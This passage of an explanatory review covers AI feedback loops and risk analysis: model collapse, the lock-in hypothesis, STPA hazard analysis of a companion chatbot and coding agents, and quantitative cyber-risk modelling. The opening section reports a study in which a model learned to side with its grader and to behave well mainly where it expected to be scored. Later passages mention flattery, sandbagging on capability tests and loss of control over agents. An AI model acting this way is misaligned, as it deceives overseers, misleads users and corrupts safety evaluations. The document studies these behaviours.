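| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any invented documents. Learning that the grader wanted honesty changed its behaviour most.

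To check whether later versions simply absorb documents better, the researchers set different parties against each other over harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. The results changed much less when the conflict was between users and leadership, so the shift seems specific to the grader.

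The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The grader in the documents was also an automated program rather than users. The result still matters for the repairs that OpenAI promised in 2025, because a reward-seeking model scored on sycophancy during training could learn to avoid flattery only where it expects to be scored. Højmark and colleagues suggest that alignment training may increasingly fail in this way, but they did not test it.

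### Model collapse

The second loop, which doesn't depend on ratings, arises when models are trained on text that earlier models wrote. In February 2024, Sam Altman estimated that ChatGPT alone was producing about a thousandth as many words each day as humanity, and some of that text ends up on the web pages that developers collect. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which each generation's output pollutes the next one's training data. Models first lose rare material, known as the tails of a distribution. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

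A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, shows how this works. Draw n numbers from it, calculate their average and their variance (a measure of spread), and draw n new numbers from the bell curve that fits those two values. Then repeat. The average of a sample lies in the middle of that particular sample, so distances measured from it tend to be slightly too small. If we calculate the variance by dividing by n, the expected result is:

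expected new variance = old variance × (1 − 1/n)

With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average. After 100 rounds, about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) remains. If the centre has not moved, values that once made up the outer 4.6% of the curve now appear about 0.1% of the time.

Shumailov and colleagues used a slightly different calculation, which divides by n − 1 so that the expected variance stays the same. They proved that the variance still shrinks to zero eventually. The average stays the same because a few runs with enormous variance offset the shrinking variance in nearly all the others. With n = 100, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues that researchers should look at what is likely to happen in a single run, not only at the average over infinitely many.

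The loss of variance depends heavily on sample size. With n = 10,000, about 99% of the variance would remain after 100 rounds, and developers train language models on trillions of words. A large sample protects rare items much less. Suppose that one document in a million contains a certain fact, and that a model which copies these frequencies perfectly writes a million new documents. The chance that none of them contains the fact is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If that happens and the next model trains only on those documents, the fact is permanently lost. The chance is still about 37% if one document in a billion contains the fact and the model writes a billion documents.

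Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on language by training a small model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles and using it to generate a dataset of the same size, on which they trained the next model. They repeated this for several generations. Later models were worse at predicting real text. These models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in every round, the decline was minor.

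### Replacing data or adding to it

Existing web text remains available after a model is trained on it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of training successive small language models on children's stories written by earlier models. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the models' errors on the test stories grew. When the new stories were added to the originals and all later ones, errors stayed level or fell. Dataset size did not fully explain the difference, because performance still declined, though more slowly, with equally large datasets made only of synthetic stories.

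They also proved a version of the result for a simple statistical model that fits straight-line relationships. If data are replaced, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, the contribution of generation i shrinks in proportion to 1/i²:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

The total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error, even though the original data become an ever smaller share of the pile.

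The experiments are less reassuring than the proof. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the study did not start from human writing. In a similar test with pictures of faces, errors kept rising slowly even when data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Average error can stay low while a model stops producing features that appear in few examples.

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one case, an image generator's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues described the same graph as avoiding collapse because the error had stopped rising.

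Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic failure is unlikely under realistic conditions, partly because leading developers already hold large stores of older human text. They still expect models to lose some rare material but cannot say how much or how fast. Schaeffer was also a lead author of the accumulation study, so the two papers are not independent assessments.

By 2026 the dispute had narrowed. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves again that collapse follows when synthetic data fully replace real data, and finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Context Collapse* (2026), which reviews the research, accepts that careful accumulation can prevent catastrophe, but also describes a 2024 proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

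These two findings can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because they concern different outcomes. Suppose a model's error levels off at 5% on mixed data, when more real data would have brought it down to 2%. Gerstgrasser and colleagues would say that the model has avoided collapse, because its error has not grown without limit. But extra data no longer reduce the error, which is the failure that Dohmatob and colleagues describe. A user might never notice this failure, even though a developer might consider it an expensive disappointment.

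The loss of rare material is more closely connected with harm to people. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that it threatens speakers of dialects and of languages with little written text, because their writing is already rare in training data. It adds that synthetic-text detectors may delete unusual but authentic writing, which would repeat the damage that word lists did to African American English in C4. This is a prediction that would be difficult to test on commercial models. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the earlier studies describe how collapse proceeds but offer no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection of text is contaminated.

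### The lock-in hypothesis

People also learn from models, and may then repeat what they learned in the messages and ratings that train the next version. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop could leave a whole population confident in a false belief. Their argument resembles the account of a single user whose chatbot echoes a suspicion, but here training spreads the belief to all users.

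In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone makes noisy measurements and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Each person then treats the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinion, so they count the same evidence twice. The group is certain to miss the truth when:

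(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person, and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The product on the left is the factor by which the weight of old evidence changes each time it passes from people to the AI and back. If the product is 0.9, old evidence fades and new measurements correct the group's mistakes. If it is 1.1, the weight of old evidence grows about 117-fold in 50 round trips, and early mistakes outweigh anything people measure later.

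Qiu and colleagues call this condition relatively weak, since with 100 people each kind of trust only has to be slightly above 0.1. Whether it is weak depends on how the AI combines opinions. If the AI averages them, each of the 100 people gets a weight of 1/100, and the product becomes 100 × 1/100 × λ₂ = λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Some people may, but this is a much stronger condition. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a large group less, and that fact-checking and other outside knowledge can work against lock-in.

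They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model held opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model. On all four topics, the group's opinions ended up close together near one extreme. The researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority and had given them no new evidence, so the simulation shows that lock-in can happen under favourable conditions but provides little evidence about people.

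Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They measured the diversity of ideas in the users' own messages about morality, politics and religion. Over the year, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested a loss of diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

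Qiu and colleagues describe this as early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A new version may change what people write because it answers differently or suits different tasks, even if it has learned nothing from earlier users. They suggest measuring a chatbot's influence on people through randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters the chatbot's replies for some participants. To test users' influence on the model, a developer would have to train one model with its users' recent messages and another without them, then compare the two models' replies.

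## Hazard analysis taken from safety engineering

The randomised experiments that Qiu and colleagues suggest need a chatbot that people already use. Engineers who build aircraft and power stations cannot wait until users are harmed, so they look for hazards during design. Researchers have tried several of these engineering methods on language models.

### Fault trees and failure tables

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s to study the US Air Force's Minuteman missile, as Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) recount in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. The analyst starts from one bad outcome, identifies the events that could produce it, joins them with AND or OR, and repeats the process for each event until only basic events remain.

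A companion chatbot, which people talk to for company, might have a crisis filter, a separate program that looks for signs that a user is in danger and replaces the model's reply with details of where to find help. A user in crisis gets no offer of help if the model doesn't make one and the filter also misses the crisis. If each misses 10% of crises and the misses are unrelated, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But if both miss the same indirectly worded messages, the figure could be as high as 10%. An analyst who thinks of this shared cause can add it to the fault tree, but nothing in the tree itself would reveal it.

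Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists every component and the ways it can fail, scores each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to get a priority number. On ten-point scales, a crash of the filter's server might get 9 × 2 × 3 = 54, and engineers would first deal with any failure that scored higher.

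Both methods treat an accident as a chain of events that starts with a failure. This suits hardware, because parts wear out at measurable rates. Software does not wear out, and Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that its failures come from its design and that only changing the design removes them. Machine learning makes this harder, since a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. When OpenAI's GPT-4o update began to flatter people, no part had broken, and the model was doing what its training had rewarded.

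### Safety as a problem of control

In the early 2000s the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed a different account of accidents, which *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) summarises. In her theory, safety is a property of the whole system and depends on how well the system keeps the behaviour of its parts within safe limits. Accidents happen when that control is inadequate, which is possible even if every part works as specified.

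The theory describes a system as a set of loops in which a controller (a person, team or program) takes control actions that affect a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses these actions using its process model, which is its working picture of the process, and many accidents happen because that picture is wrong or out of date. For example, the anti-theft devices that stranded rental cars on a ferry had no feedback to show whether a thief or a ferry was moving the car.

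System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, turns this theory into a procedure.

### STPA on a companion chatbot

The following example is invented and deliberately small. Its parts are a company, a language model, a crisis filter and a user.

The analyst begins with losses, the outcomes that the people involved want to avoid. Here L1 is the death or injury of a user, and L2 is the exposure of a user's private messages. Next come the hazards that the company can control:

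- H1: A user in crisis carries on an ordinary conversation without an offer of help. [L1]
- H2: People with no good reason to read a user's messages can read them. [L2]

Reversing a hazard gives a constraint. For H1, the product must offer help to every user in crisis.

The analyst then draws a control diagram, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up. The same information fits in a table:

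| Controller | Control action | What it acts on | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Trains the model and writes its system prompt | Model | Test results, users' ratings |
| Company | Sets how easily the filter raises an alarm | Crisis filter | Number of alarms, complaints about them |
| Crisis filter | Replaces the model's reply with details of where to find help | Conversation | The user's latest message |
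| Model | Suggests, reassures, asks questions | User | The user's next message |
| User | Continues, changes or ends the conversation | Model | The model's replies |

The second row already contains a problem, because the company learns how many alarms the filter raises and how many people complain, but not how many crises the filter misses.

For every control action, the analyst asks whether it could lead to a hazard in any of four ways. The crisis filter might produce these answers:

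- Absent: the filter lets an ordinary reply through when the user is in crisis.
- Present but harmful: the filter interrupts someone who is grieving for a friend, and that person learns to avoid the words that triggered it, which could hide a real crisis later.
- Badly timed: the filter acts only after the model has encouraged a dangerous plan.
- Wrong duration: the filter acts once, then lets the same conversation resume.

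Each answer is an unsafe control action. Rismani and colleagues list five things that a full statement of one must contain: the controller, the type of error, the control action, the context and the link to a hazard. Written out in full, the first answer becomes:

> The crisis filter does not replace the model's reply with details of where to find help when the user has shown signs of crisis over several messages, none of them alarming by itself. [H1]

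The context, which is everything after "when", makes the statement useful. An engineer could do little with "the filter misses a crisis".

The analyst next writes loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe control action could occur. The filter might read only one message at a time and so lack the information it needs. Or the company might have made the filter less sensitive after complaints about false alarms, with no figures on missed crises to weigh against the complaints. In both scenarios every part works as specified. The analyst also considers what happens if the filter does act, since the user might dismiss its message and go on talking.

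Safety requirements follow from the scenarios. The filter must assess the whole conversation, not just the latest message. Trained staff must check a random sample of conversations for missed crises, and the company must review the results before it changes the filter's sensitivity. Each requirement traces back to H1 and L1, so anyone who later considers dropping it can see why it was added.

The staff checks let employees read private conversations, which is close to H2, so the analyst would add the checks to the diagram and repeat the steps. Someone must also decide how many conversations to sample. If one conversation in a thousand involves a crisis, a random sample of 500 will contain none about 61% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰). The one-in-a-thousand figure has to come from outside STPA.

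An analyst with a fault tree could have found the same scenarios, but STPA has the advantage of a checklist that covers them, and some experimental evidence suggests that this helps. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner trained 21 students in STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, then divided them into three groups. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system). On average, STPA accounted for 44% of the safety requirements that the students found with any method, compared with 33% for FMEA and 23% for fault trees. STPA took longer, at 116 minutes compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees, but it still produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA.

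The sessions lasted two hours, so the groups using STPA may not have had time to list every requirement they could have found. But a count does not show which requirements were correct or important, and the comparison comes from only nine lists, all written by people with little experience of safety analysis.

### OpenAI's analysis of Codex

OpenAI produced an early hazard analysis of a language model, its code-writing model Codex. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) followed a US military safety standard instead of STPA, so they drew no control diagram. They started by testing what Codex could do, because nobody fully understood a language model's abilities in the way that engineers normally understand what a brake can do.

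They then defined four kinds of loss: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discriminatory harm, and errors with serious consequences. Each hazard received a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The combination determined what the company should do. Their sample entries include these:

| Hazard | Rating before safeguards | Rating after |
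|---|---|---|
| Codex writes code that encodes bias | 2B: stop and fix immediately | 2C: senior management decides |
| Codex adds bugs when the user's own code has bugs | 2B: stop and fix immediately | 2C: senior management decides |
| Malicious groups use Codex to build dangerous systems such as weapons | 1E: acceptable after management review | 3E: acceptable after management review |

The ratings are less exact than they look. The letters are categories that the analysts chose with help from their tests, because they often lacked the data to calculate a probability. In the last row, the safeguards lowered the severity from catastrophic to major but did not change the decision.

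Likelihood ratings can also go out of date. The "improbable" rating in the last row reflected the limits of Codex in 2022, when it could manage only small, tightly specified programming tasks. Coding agents now often work for hours or a day on a single task, so nobody should apply that rating to them. Khlaaf and colleagues recommended testing the model's abilities throughout the product's life, which would catch this kind of change.

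The hazard analysis of Codex gave a model that encourages suicide in a therapy setting as one example of direct harm. It appeared in the same year that OpenAI released ChatGPT, and chat logs from later users contain replies that encouraged self-harm. The analysis did not commit OpenAI to any safeguard in a chatbot, because it was about Codex. Still, it shows that listing a harm gives little protection unless someone makes preventing it a requirement for the product in which it occurs.

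In 2023, after leaving OpenAI, Khlaaf argued that the framework's sources of hazards, such as "application" and "system design", were too general to help an analyst identify particular hazards systematically. Khlaaf also found it unclear how to use the framework for a model with many purposes, and proposed analysing each intended use separately, within stated operating conditions, much as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general. This is sensible for a companion chatbot, but analysing each use of a general-purpose model would be laborious.

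### The PHASE guideline

Rismani and colleagues tested whether STPA itself would work for AI by applying it to three cases. The first was a Dutch system that uses linear regression, a simple statistical method, to warn of sepsis in premature babies. The second was a Canadian project to set insulin doses by reinforcement learning, and the third was the use of image generators by artists who make storyboards for videos. The lead author carried out the analyses, drew three control diagrams for each case, and checked the findings with specialists and against published research.

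The steps needed few changes. The losses varied far more than in traditional safety work, from the death or injury of a baby at the top of the hospital's list to a loss of creativity at the top of the artists' list. Missing feedback between teams was a common cause in the loss scenarios. For example, people building an image model often reuse a dataset that another group collected earlier, with no way to report problems back to that group.

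Rismani and colleagues used these cases to write PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for people with no training in safety engineering. They say it lets analysts find hazards that arise from the system as a whole, take account of social causes of harm, connect each harm to whoever could prevent it, and keep track of new hazards as the system changes.

The case studies support these claims unevenly. They contain system-wide hazards and social causes, and the diagrams show who controls what. The claim about tracking changes comes from reasoning about how the diagrams work, not from following a system as it changed. Only four graduate students tested the guideline, in an early draft, and their comments helped make its language clearer. To learn whether PHASE improves an analysis, researchers would need to compare the hazards people find with and without it.

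None of the cases was a chatbot, and applying STPA to a companion chatbot exposes one of the limits that Rismani and colleagues acknowledge. STPA describes every relationship as control and feedback, so it is poorly suited to describing people who influence each other or decide together. The chatbot table has one row in which the model acts on the user and another in which the user acts on the model, but neither shows how a belief grows as it passes back and forth, which is what the equations of Chandra and colleagues describe. STPA can show that such a loop exists and that nobody is monitoring it, but not how fast the loop runs.

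### Trail maps and coding agents

Language models have since become both the subject of STPA and a tool for doing it. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, analysed a ChatGPT-based assistant that recommends hiking trails, with GPT-4o helping at each step. They listed 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. GPT-4o could go through all the losses in a few minutes for less than $2.

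Some of the hazards are ones a developer could easily overlook, such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions. Others are hazards only in a loose sense. "System lacks a centralized dashboard", for example, describes a missing safeguard, which does not hurt anyone on its own. Hong and colleagues designed safeguards for only three of the 50 hazards and examined only one control action for ways it could be unsafe. Once a model can write the list with so little effort, most of the remaining work is deciding which hazards matter.

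In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied hazard analysis to an imaginary but typical AI company whose engineers use a coding agent on the company's own software. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and two related methods. They rejected fault trees because these assume a clear triggering event, and people may lose control of an agent gradually. They also rejected failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) because it is poorly suited to risks that arise from how components interact.

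Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to find ways that an order to stop the agent could arrive too late, for example because the company's decision procedure is slow. They also used a method for analysing early design documents and found that the published safety frameworks name someone who can expand the use of a model but no counterpart who can restrict it. A third method, which looks at ordinary variation in how people work, suggested that safeguards could weaken together through small, reasonable changes, such as granting another exception or removing an alarm that never seems to find anything. They stress that they analysed public documents and do not know whether any company has these problems.

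It is also unclear how much developers use such methods. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that the leading companies' safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops and internal discussions but described no structured way of finding hazards, though a company might use a structured method without publishing it.

### Different analysts, different hazards

Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts would probably have drawn different diagrams and found different hazards, and they call their results "one defensible application" of each method. The level of detail varies even within their paper. Their STPA diagram of the imaginary company has three controllers, while their model of the published documents has 15. Both levels of detail may suit their purpose, but an analyst can find unsafe control actions only for controllers on the diagram.

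The choice of boundary similarly affects which scenarios and requirements the analysis produces. If the analyst of the companion chatbot had included only the software, the analysis would have left out the company's managers and the scenario in which they make the filter less sensitive. The system as drawn already excludes the user's family and the government regulator. Someone who thought a regulator should be able to order changes to the filter would draw a wider boundary and write different requirements.

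The obvious way to measure this variation is to have several people analyse the same system independently and compare their results. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, a 2023 paper on software that adjusts itself while running, describes such a test but leaves it to future work. The student experiment cannot provide this comparison, because no two groups used the same method on the same system.

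Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, but with language models as the analysts. Five models applied STPA to an emergency brake, a drug infusion pump and a landing system for drones. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The software made every model consider all four types of error for every control action, so skipped error types cannot explain the gap. The models must have put different numbers of control actions in their diagrams, or dismissed different shares of the possible errors as not applicable.

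When the researchers reran four of the models with different random settings, the totals usually changed little, so each model was fairly consistent with itself while differing from the others. The longest list may contain more trivial or repeated entries, so it is not necessarily the best. People might agree with one another more or less than the models did.

Even comparing lists is difficult. An early version of the software reported total disagreement between models because they used different names for the same controllers. A later version compared the words in each entry, but its agreement rates were still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than those from a program that compared meanings. Anyone who tests human analysts will face the same problem.

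### Time, access and likelihood

STPA is slow when people do it by hand. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The results justified the time, but the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, not injuries to users. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks could not repeat five months of work for each version, although it could keep the diagram and revise only the parts that had changed.

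Language models can shorten hazard analysis, but their output needs checking. Tetteh and colleagues warn that an unsupervised tool may cite a safety standard that does not exist or write a requirement too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Their software flags words like "adequate" and "timely" to catch vague requirements, though this check cannot detect requirements that are missing.

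Access is a harder problem for outsiders. Carlucci and colleagues worried that there would be too little public information, but found enough to build a plausible diagram. Only a company's own records, though, could show whether its safeguards are weakening. An outside analyst of the companion chatbot would not know how sensitive the filter is or who may change it. The company's analysts would know, but they may be reluctant to record an embarrassing hazard. Rismani and colleagues warn that a poor analysis can be worse than none if a company uses it to justify an unsafe design.

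Finally, STPA does not produce probabilities. A list of 183 unsafe control actions comes in no particular order, and Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank theirs because a ranking based on public data would have given a false impression of precision. A company can fix some hazards without knowing how likely they are, particularly when the fix is cheap. But it can't set the sensitivity of a crisis filter this way, because a more sensitive filter catches more crises and also interrupts more people who are not in danger. The STPA checklist classifies both missed crises and needless interruptions as unsafe, so to choose a setting, the company needs to know how often each would happen and how much harm it would do.

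## Estimating the probability and size of harm

Quantitative risk modelling produces the estimates a company needs for decisions such as how sensitive to make a crisis filter. The analyst splits the path from hazard to harm into steps that people can measure or at least guess, assigns a probability to each step and a size to the harm, and combines them.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a six-step method for modeling AI risk in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply it to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Both papers come from the research organisation SaferAI. In other work from SaferAI, Touzet and colleagues argue that scores on tests of dangerous capabilities are inputs to a risk model, not its output. For example, a high score on a hacking test is not enough to estimate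 how many victims to expect.

### A scam in numbers

An invented scam shows the arithmetic. Suppose that 1,000 offenders each make 200 attempts a year to trick someone into sending money, that 1% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $500. The yearly loss is:

1,000 × 200 × 0.01 × $500 = $1 million

Now the offenders start using a language model. They write messages faster, so they make five times as many attempts, and the messages are more convincing, so 1.5% succeed:

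1,000 × 1,000 × 0.015 × $500 = $7.5 million

The model accounts for $6.5 million of the loss, because the other $1 million would have been lost without it. Murray and colleagues call this difference the marginal risk, and they call the increase due to AI "uplift".

The $6.5 million increase is harder to divide between the two changes. The extra attempts alone would have added $4 million and the better messages alone $0.5 million. The other $2 million arises only because both happened. The cyber study divides the increase by comparing logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. By that method, the extra attempts account for ln 5 ÷ ln 7.5, or about 80%, of the increase. AI therefore made the most difference by increasing the number of attempts, but that isn't necessarily the best place to intervene, since halving either the attempts or the success rate would halve the loss.

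### The six steps

The first step is to choose scenarios. For cyber risk, Murray and colleagues combined lists of attackers, targets and types of attack into 560 possible scenarios. The cyber study modelled nine of them. They preferred scenarios that had happened before or in which AI seemed likely to help, and acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks over new ones that AI might make possible.

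Next they split each scenario into the four factors used for the scam: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. They usually have to split the chance of success further. If an attack has five necessary steps and each succeeds 80% of the time once the previous one has worked, the whole attack succeeds 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. If either of two independent routes is enough, and their chances of success are 30% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%.

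Dividing an attack into smaller steps makes each estimate easier and shows where the attack might fail. But a very detailed model will leave out routes that an expert would allow for in a single overall judgement. Different experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate the steps.

The third step is to estimate the baseline, the risk without AI, from historical rates, case studies and incident reports. A specialist then reviews the estimate. To check that reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is reassuring, though they tested only one person.

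The fourth step links the risk model to something that researchers can measure in an AI system. Murray and colleagues considered incident reports, but judged that those involving AI were too scarce and went out of date quickly, so they chose benchmarks instead. The cyber study uses two, Cybench and BountyBench, which contain security tasks of varying difficulty.

In the fifth step, experts consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimate how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a given step of a real-world attack, using a model for which that task is the hardest it can reliably complete. Their estimates form a curve from test scores to risk, so researchers can test a new model and read off an estimate without questioning the experts again.

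The sixth step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible losses, from which an analyst can say, for example, that there is a 10% chance of losing more than a certain sum in a year.

### What experts provide

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probability estimates from specialists when data are missing. Murray and colleagues follow a version called the IDEA protocol, in which experts make estimates alone, discuss them as a group, and revise them privately before the researchers combine the revised figures. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two.

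The range matters as well as the best guess. For quantities such as money, the researchers fit a curve whose average is:

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

If an expert's best guess for the loss per scam is $500, and we assume for simplicity that every loss falls within the expert's limits of $100 and $3,000, the average loss is ($100 + 4 × $500 + $3,000) ÷ 6 = $850. The average is well above the best guess because there is a small chance of very large losses.

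Good elicitation takes a lot of work. For the cyber study, the researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. One scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, had ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert had to make about 50 estimates in each of two rounds. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

Because of this burden, human experts made estimates for only that one scenario. For the others, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different kinds of security specialist and give estimates. One human expert then checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

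### What the cyber models found

Expected losses were higher in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers had access to the best AI of autumn 2025. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. Expected losses rose further when the researchers assumed an AI that could complete every task in both benchmarks. AI did not consistently help beginners more than skilled attackers, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase across all the scenarios.

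AI appeared to lower the risk in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts attributed this to the tools of the time, which could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues identify a second cause, which is that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. This lowers the average. In the scam example, suppose the best guess with AI rises from $500 to $550, but the limits narrow to $300 and $800. The model's estimate of the average falls 35%, from $850 to $550, even though the expert thinks a typical scam now costs more. The two decreases may therefore partly reflect how the simulated experts express uncertainty.

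Comparing the simulated experts with human experts on the small-business scenario gives a further reason to distrust the totals. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. If all three quantities in the model were 70% lower, their product would be 0.3³ = 2.7% of the human figure, or about 37 times smaller. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increases the risk actually differed by more than a factor of ten in places. If human experts had estimated all nine scenarios, the reported increases might have been much larger.

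That would not necessarily have made them more accurate. One human expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a value three times lower. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Experts who disagreed with the rest of the group did not always give wider ranges, so some of them were probably overconfident.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They published them so that other specialists can identify the particular estimate they disagree with, which is hard to do with a statement that AI "significantly" increases risk. Numerical predictions can also be checked against events. One of the models predicts a rise in a certain kind of ransomware attack once AI can complete all of BountyBench, and the researchers think the rise would be large enough for security companies to notice. If AI reaches that level and no rise appears, that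 will be evidence against the model. The test would still be noisy, since AI and cybercrime are both changing quickly and better defences could also explain the absence of a rise.

### How error grows

Small mistakes in each step can become a large mistake in the total. Suppose a chain has five steps and each estimate may be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. Because the steps multiply, it is the logarithms of the errors that add, and the spread of a sum of five independent errors grows with the square root of five:

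3^√5 ≈ 12

If all five errors point the same way, nothing cancels:

3⁵ = 243

For an estimated loss of $1 million, the first case gives a range of about $86,000 to $12 million, which might still help someone choose between two defences. The second gives a range of about $4,000 to $243 million, which is so wide that it provides almost no information.

Errors in different estimates can easily be in the same direction. Experts may share an assumption about how fast criminals adopt new tools. Testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do, or the model may deliberately perform badly, and either problem would lower every estimate that depends on the test score. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such underperformance would outweigh any other factor if they added it to their models. Their simulation draws all its values from one expert at a time, which keeps a pessimist's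 high guesses together, but a mistake that all the experts make will not widen the final range.

The models also leave out some real connections. If an attack becomes more likely to succeed, more people will presumably try it. In the scam example, another 500 offenders attracted by the 1.5% success rate would raise the loss from $7.5 million to $11.25 million. Murray and colleagues mention this link but do not model it. They add that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss, not how much losses vary between single events, so the ranges probably underestimate risks in which a few very large losses make up most of the total.

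The method fits other language model harms less well. The network that joins the factors has no loops, so it cannot directly represent a conversation in which a chatbot and a user reinforce each other's claims. Murray and colleagues think the method could extend to biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, but they don't claim this for bias or effects on jobs.

### The record of forecasts about AI

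Many of the numbers come from people's judgement, so it helps to know how accurately people have judged AI before. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who writes about AI, scored 18 months of forecasts, including some of Todd's own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

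| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
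| AI solves an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | Seems to have solved one in September 2026, and hundreds of other important open problems by October |

Todd's first two forecasts were higher than most other panelists' forecasts, so the typical error was larger than the table suggests.

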